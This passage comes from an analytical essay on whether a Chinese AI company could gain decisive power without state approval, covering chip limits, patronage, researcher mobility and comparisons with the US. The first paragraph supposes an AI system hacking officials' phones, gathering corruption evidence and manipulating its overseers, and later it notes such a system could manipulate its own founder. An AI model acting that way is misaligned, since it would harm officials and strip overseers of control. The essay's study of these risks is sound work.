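The last premise assumes that the company cannot influence officials, but its AI system might give it leverage over them before the system could defeat every laboratory in the world. The system might be able to break into officials' phones, collect evidence of corruption or manipulate the people responsible for supervising it. The company would need to neutralise only a few dozen overseers, which is far easier than achieving global dominance.

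This is the most serious gap in the argument, though several things narrow it. The state's powers are split among competing agencies, so a company that had captured the local CAC office would still have to worry about state security, the Party's discipline commission and the police. A blackmailed official could also confess to one of them. Soldiers could still enter the building that houses the company's machines.

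The company would also have to solve the problem of controlling its AI first, because a system that could manipulate officials could also manipulate the company's founder. If the plan succeeded, the company would in effect have taken over part of the Chinese state, which is closer to a coup than to the exit that writers on AI risk have in mind.

A founder allied with one faction might have a powerful patron who could protect the laboratory from regulators and tell other officials to leave it alone. But patronage has not been reliable protection. Relatives of former leaders reportedly held stakes in Ant, and those stakes may have helped to sink its listing. A patron would also expect something in return, and if he decided how the company used the system, the result would be a state exit or one faction's seizure of power. The company would stay independent only if its patron protected it without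 understanding its plans, and his rivals in the leadership would have good reason to explain those plans to him or to Xi.

Many leading Chinese-born researchers work in the United States. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the US that year. Some of them might well contribute to an exit there, but an American company would carry it out. This does not contradict the conclusion, which is about companies in China.

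A group that tried to leave a Chinese laboratory now would run into the travel limits, and it would have to find chips abroad.

Officials might know about a company's AI project and let it continue. If they also know that the company intends to disable its rivals, they have in effect approved the plan, and the company could hardly claim to be acting alone. If they don't know, the company is relying on keeping its plan secret while officials know about its research.

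A narrow case remains between the two, in which officials suspect what the company could do but wait too long to act, either because they disagree about how to respond or because they assume they could take over at the last moment. Their reluctance to damage a national champion makes this plausible. The premises allow for it, because a state that wants control may still put off taking it.

### How strong the conclusion is for each grade of independence

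The case that no Chinese company could secure an exit without the state's knowledge is strong as long as building a decisive system takes tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese project of that size depends on officials' approval, scarce domestic chips, or foreign data centres that the US government is closing to Chinese customers. The case would be much weaker if a new method let a few hundred chips do the same work, because the project would then look like any other start-up and officials would have no particular reason to inspect it.

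An exit that the state tolerates is the hardest kind to rule out. Physical obstacles matter less because officials could help the company get chips, and the outcome depends on the judgement of a few leaders who have sometimes been slow to see what a technology meant. Such an exit is still unlikely, because those leaders would have to tolerate the company until its lead became decisive, and the foreign consequences of an exit would give them a strong reason to intervene. But this is a prediction about how leaders would behave, and nobody outside their circle can be very confident of it.

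The conclusion is strongest for an exit against the state's will. The police can reach the company's engineers, data centres and electricity supply, and its founder probably could not leave the country. A company that openly refused an order would also lose the advantage of surprise. It could succeed only if its system already gave it power over the officials who were supposed to enforce the order. It would have had to gain that power unnoticed, and so would have faced the obstacles to acting in secret.

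### What is peculiar to China

Much of the argument would apply to any company under a capable government. According to The Cairo Review, a 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report on powerful models, and in 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for seeing new models 30 days early and temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models. An American company close to a decisive lead should therefore expect its government to notice and to want control. The question is more pressing for American companies, which are closer to such a lead because they have the chips. The main difference is how long a company could resist its government. Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on the military's use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. American companies can also challenge orders in independent courts,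 and when a lead lasts only months, a lawsuit that delays an order by half a year could help a company as much as winning the case. A Chinese company has no comparable way to refuse in public or to win a delay, its staff include members of the ruling party, and its researchers may need permission to go abroad.
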